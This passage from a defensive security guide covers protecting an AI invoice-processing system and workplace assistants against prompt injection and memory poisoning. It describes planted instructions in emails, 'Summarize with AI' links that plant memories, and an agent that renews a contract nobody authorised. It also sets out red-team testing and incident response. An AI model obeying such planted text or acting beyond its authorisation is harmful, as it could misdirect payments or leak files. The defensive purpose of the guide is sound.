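| Email the payroll file to an outsider | May send it | Gives the reading model no way to open the file or send anything |

The matching step also catches mistakes that don't involve an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription. The supplier and amount may be within the rules, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a new contract. In the hotel group's system, a renewal without a purchase order would stop at step 3.

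An attacker who controls the reading model can still put false numbers in the form. If those numbers match a real order and a confirmed delivery, the system drafts a payment to the genuine supplier, perhaps for the wrong amount. That can cause a dispute, but it doesn't give an outsider any money. A dishonest supplier could still overcharge within the limits of an order, as it could before the group used AI.

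The redesign takes some staff time. If the group receives 400 invoices a month and 60 don't match, handling those 60 at five minutes each takes five hours. Staff must also release the other 340 payments, which they can do in batches. They can no longer just tell the assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

### Saved memories and pre-filled links

An assistant that handles outside text shouldn't be able to save memories without someone's agreement. The invoice reader doesn't need memories, so the group can switch them off. Employees who use a general assistant should look through its saved memories now and then and delete any they don't recognise. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, they can also turn memory off.

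Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give its sources. This may reveal a planted preference, but the saved note that planted it can also influence the explanation. Asking the original question again with memory turned off is a better test.

A security team can also search for the links with pre-filled prompts that Microsoft found behind some "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft recommends looking for web addresses that point to an AI assistant and contain a prompt with words such as "remember", "trusted source", "in future conversations" or "cite". It has published queries for searching emails, Teams messages and records of clicked links. Companies that use other security products can run similar searches on web traffic logs or browser histories.

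A search match in an email shows that someone received a link, while a match in the click records shows that someone opened it. Neither proves that the assistant saved anything, so the next step is to check the memories it has saved for that person. Some matches will be harmless, since a student might use a link that asks for a summary with citations. The English keywords will miss prompts in other languages, so a group with Spanish-speaking staff should add Spanish keywords.

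### Testing before release

Before the invoice system goes live, the group should test a copy with invented suppliers and no real money. The testers put harmless instructions in emails and attachments, then record how often the model follows them and how often a payment reaches the bank. The model will probably always follow some of the instructions, but the system must stop any resulting payment before it reaches the bank.

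In the most useful test, a tester takes the place of the reading model and fills in the form with the worst values they can think of. If money moves as a result, the design has failed, however well the model resists attacks. The test needs no prompt injection and stays valid when the supplier replaces the model.

A small test can miss an attack that sometimes works. If an attack has a 3% chance of working, 100 independent attempts will all fail about 5% of the time (0.97^100 = 0.048). A company that sees no successes in 100 attempts can therefore rule out success rates well above 3%, but not a rate of 1% or 2%. Testers should also revise attacks that fail, because Ma and colleagues found that a fixed set of attacks often made defences look stronger than they were.

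The list of risks for applications built on language models published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, can help a company find gaps in its test plan. It ranks prompt injection first and lists "excessive agency", giving a model more power than its job requires, as a separate risk. A company that buys a filter against prompt injection may still have done nothing about excessive agency.

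MITRE ATLAS is a coded catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. OpenAI recommends it for working out how untrusted text could lead to a harmful action. Microsoft labelled the "Summarize with AI" links with the ATLAS codes for prompt injection and memory poisoning, so other companies' security teams can file similar cases under the same codes. ATLAS doesn't show whether a company's own defences, such as a payment limit, work.

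The group should repeat the tests whenever the system gains a tool or a permission. OpenAI notes that an update can let a previously read-only connection make changes, and that two tools that are safe on their own can be dangerous together.

### Responding to an attack

Attackers usually need several tries, and their failures leave traces. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which can reveal an attack early. If the invoice reader normally produces two or three rejected forms a day and suddenly produces 40 in a morning, someone should check the emails that led to them.

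To investigate an incident, the finance team needs logs that show who started each task, what the agent tried to do, who approved it and what changed as a result. The logs should not include a full copy of every email, because attackers could steal the stored messages.

OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Stopping an agent and cancelling its access are separate jobs, because a stopped agent's login may still work and cancelling the login may not end a task already under way. Cline had fixed the flaw in its bot days before the unauthorised release, but the attacker could still publish because the company had not properly cancelled the exposed credential.

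To contain the attack, the hotel group would block the sender and cancel the software's bank login. The team would then delete any false drafts and check recent payments against delivery records. If an assistant with memory had read the same email, someone would need to check what the assistant had saved. Afterwards, the team should add the email to its test set.

The group should practise this in advance, with named people who have the authority to switch the assistant off on a Friday evening. They will be more willing to switch it off if staff can still pay the linen supplier by hand on Monday.
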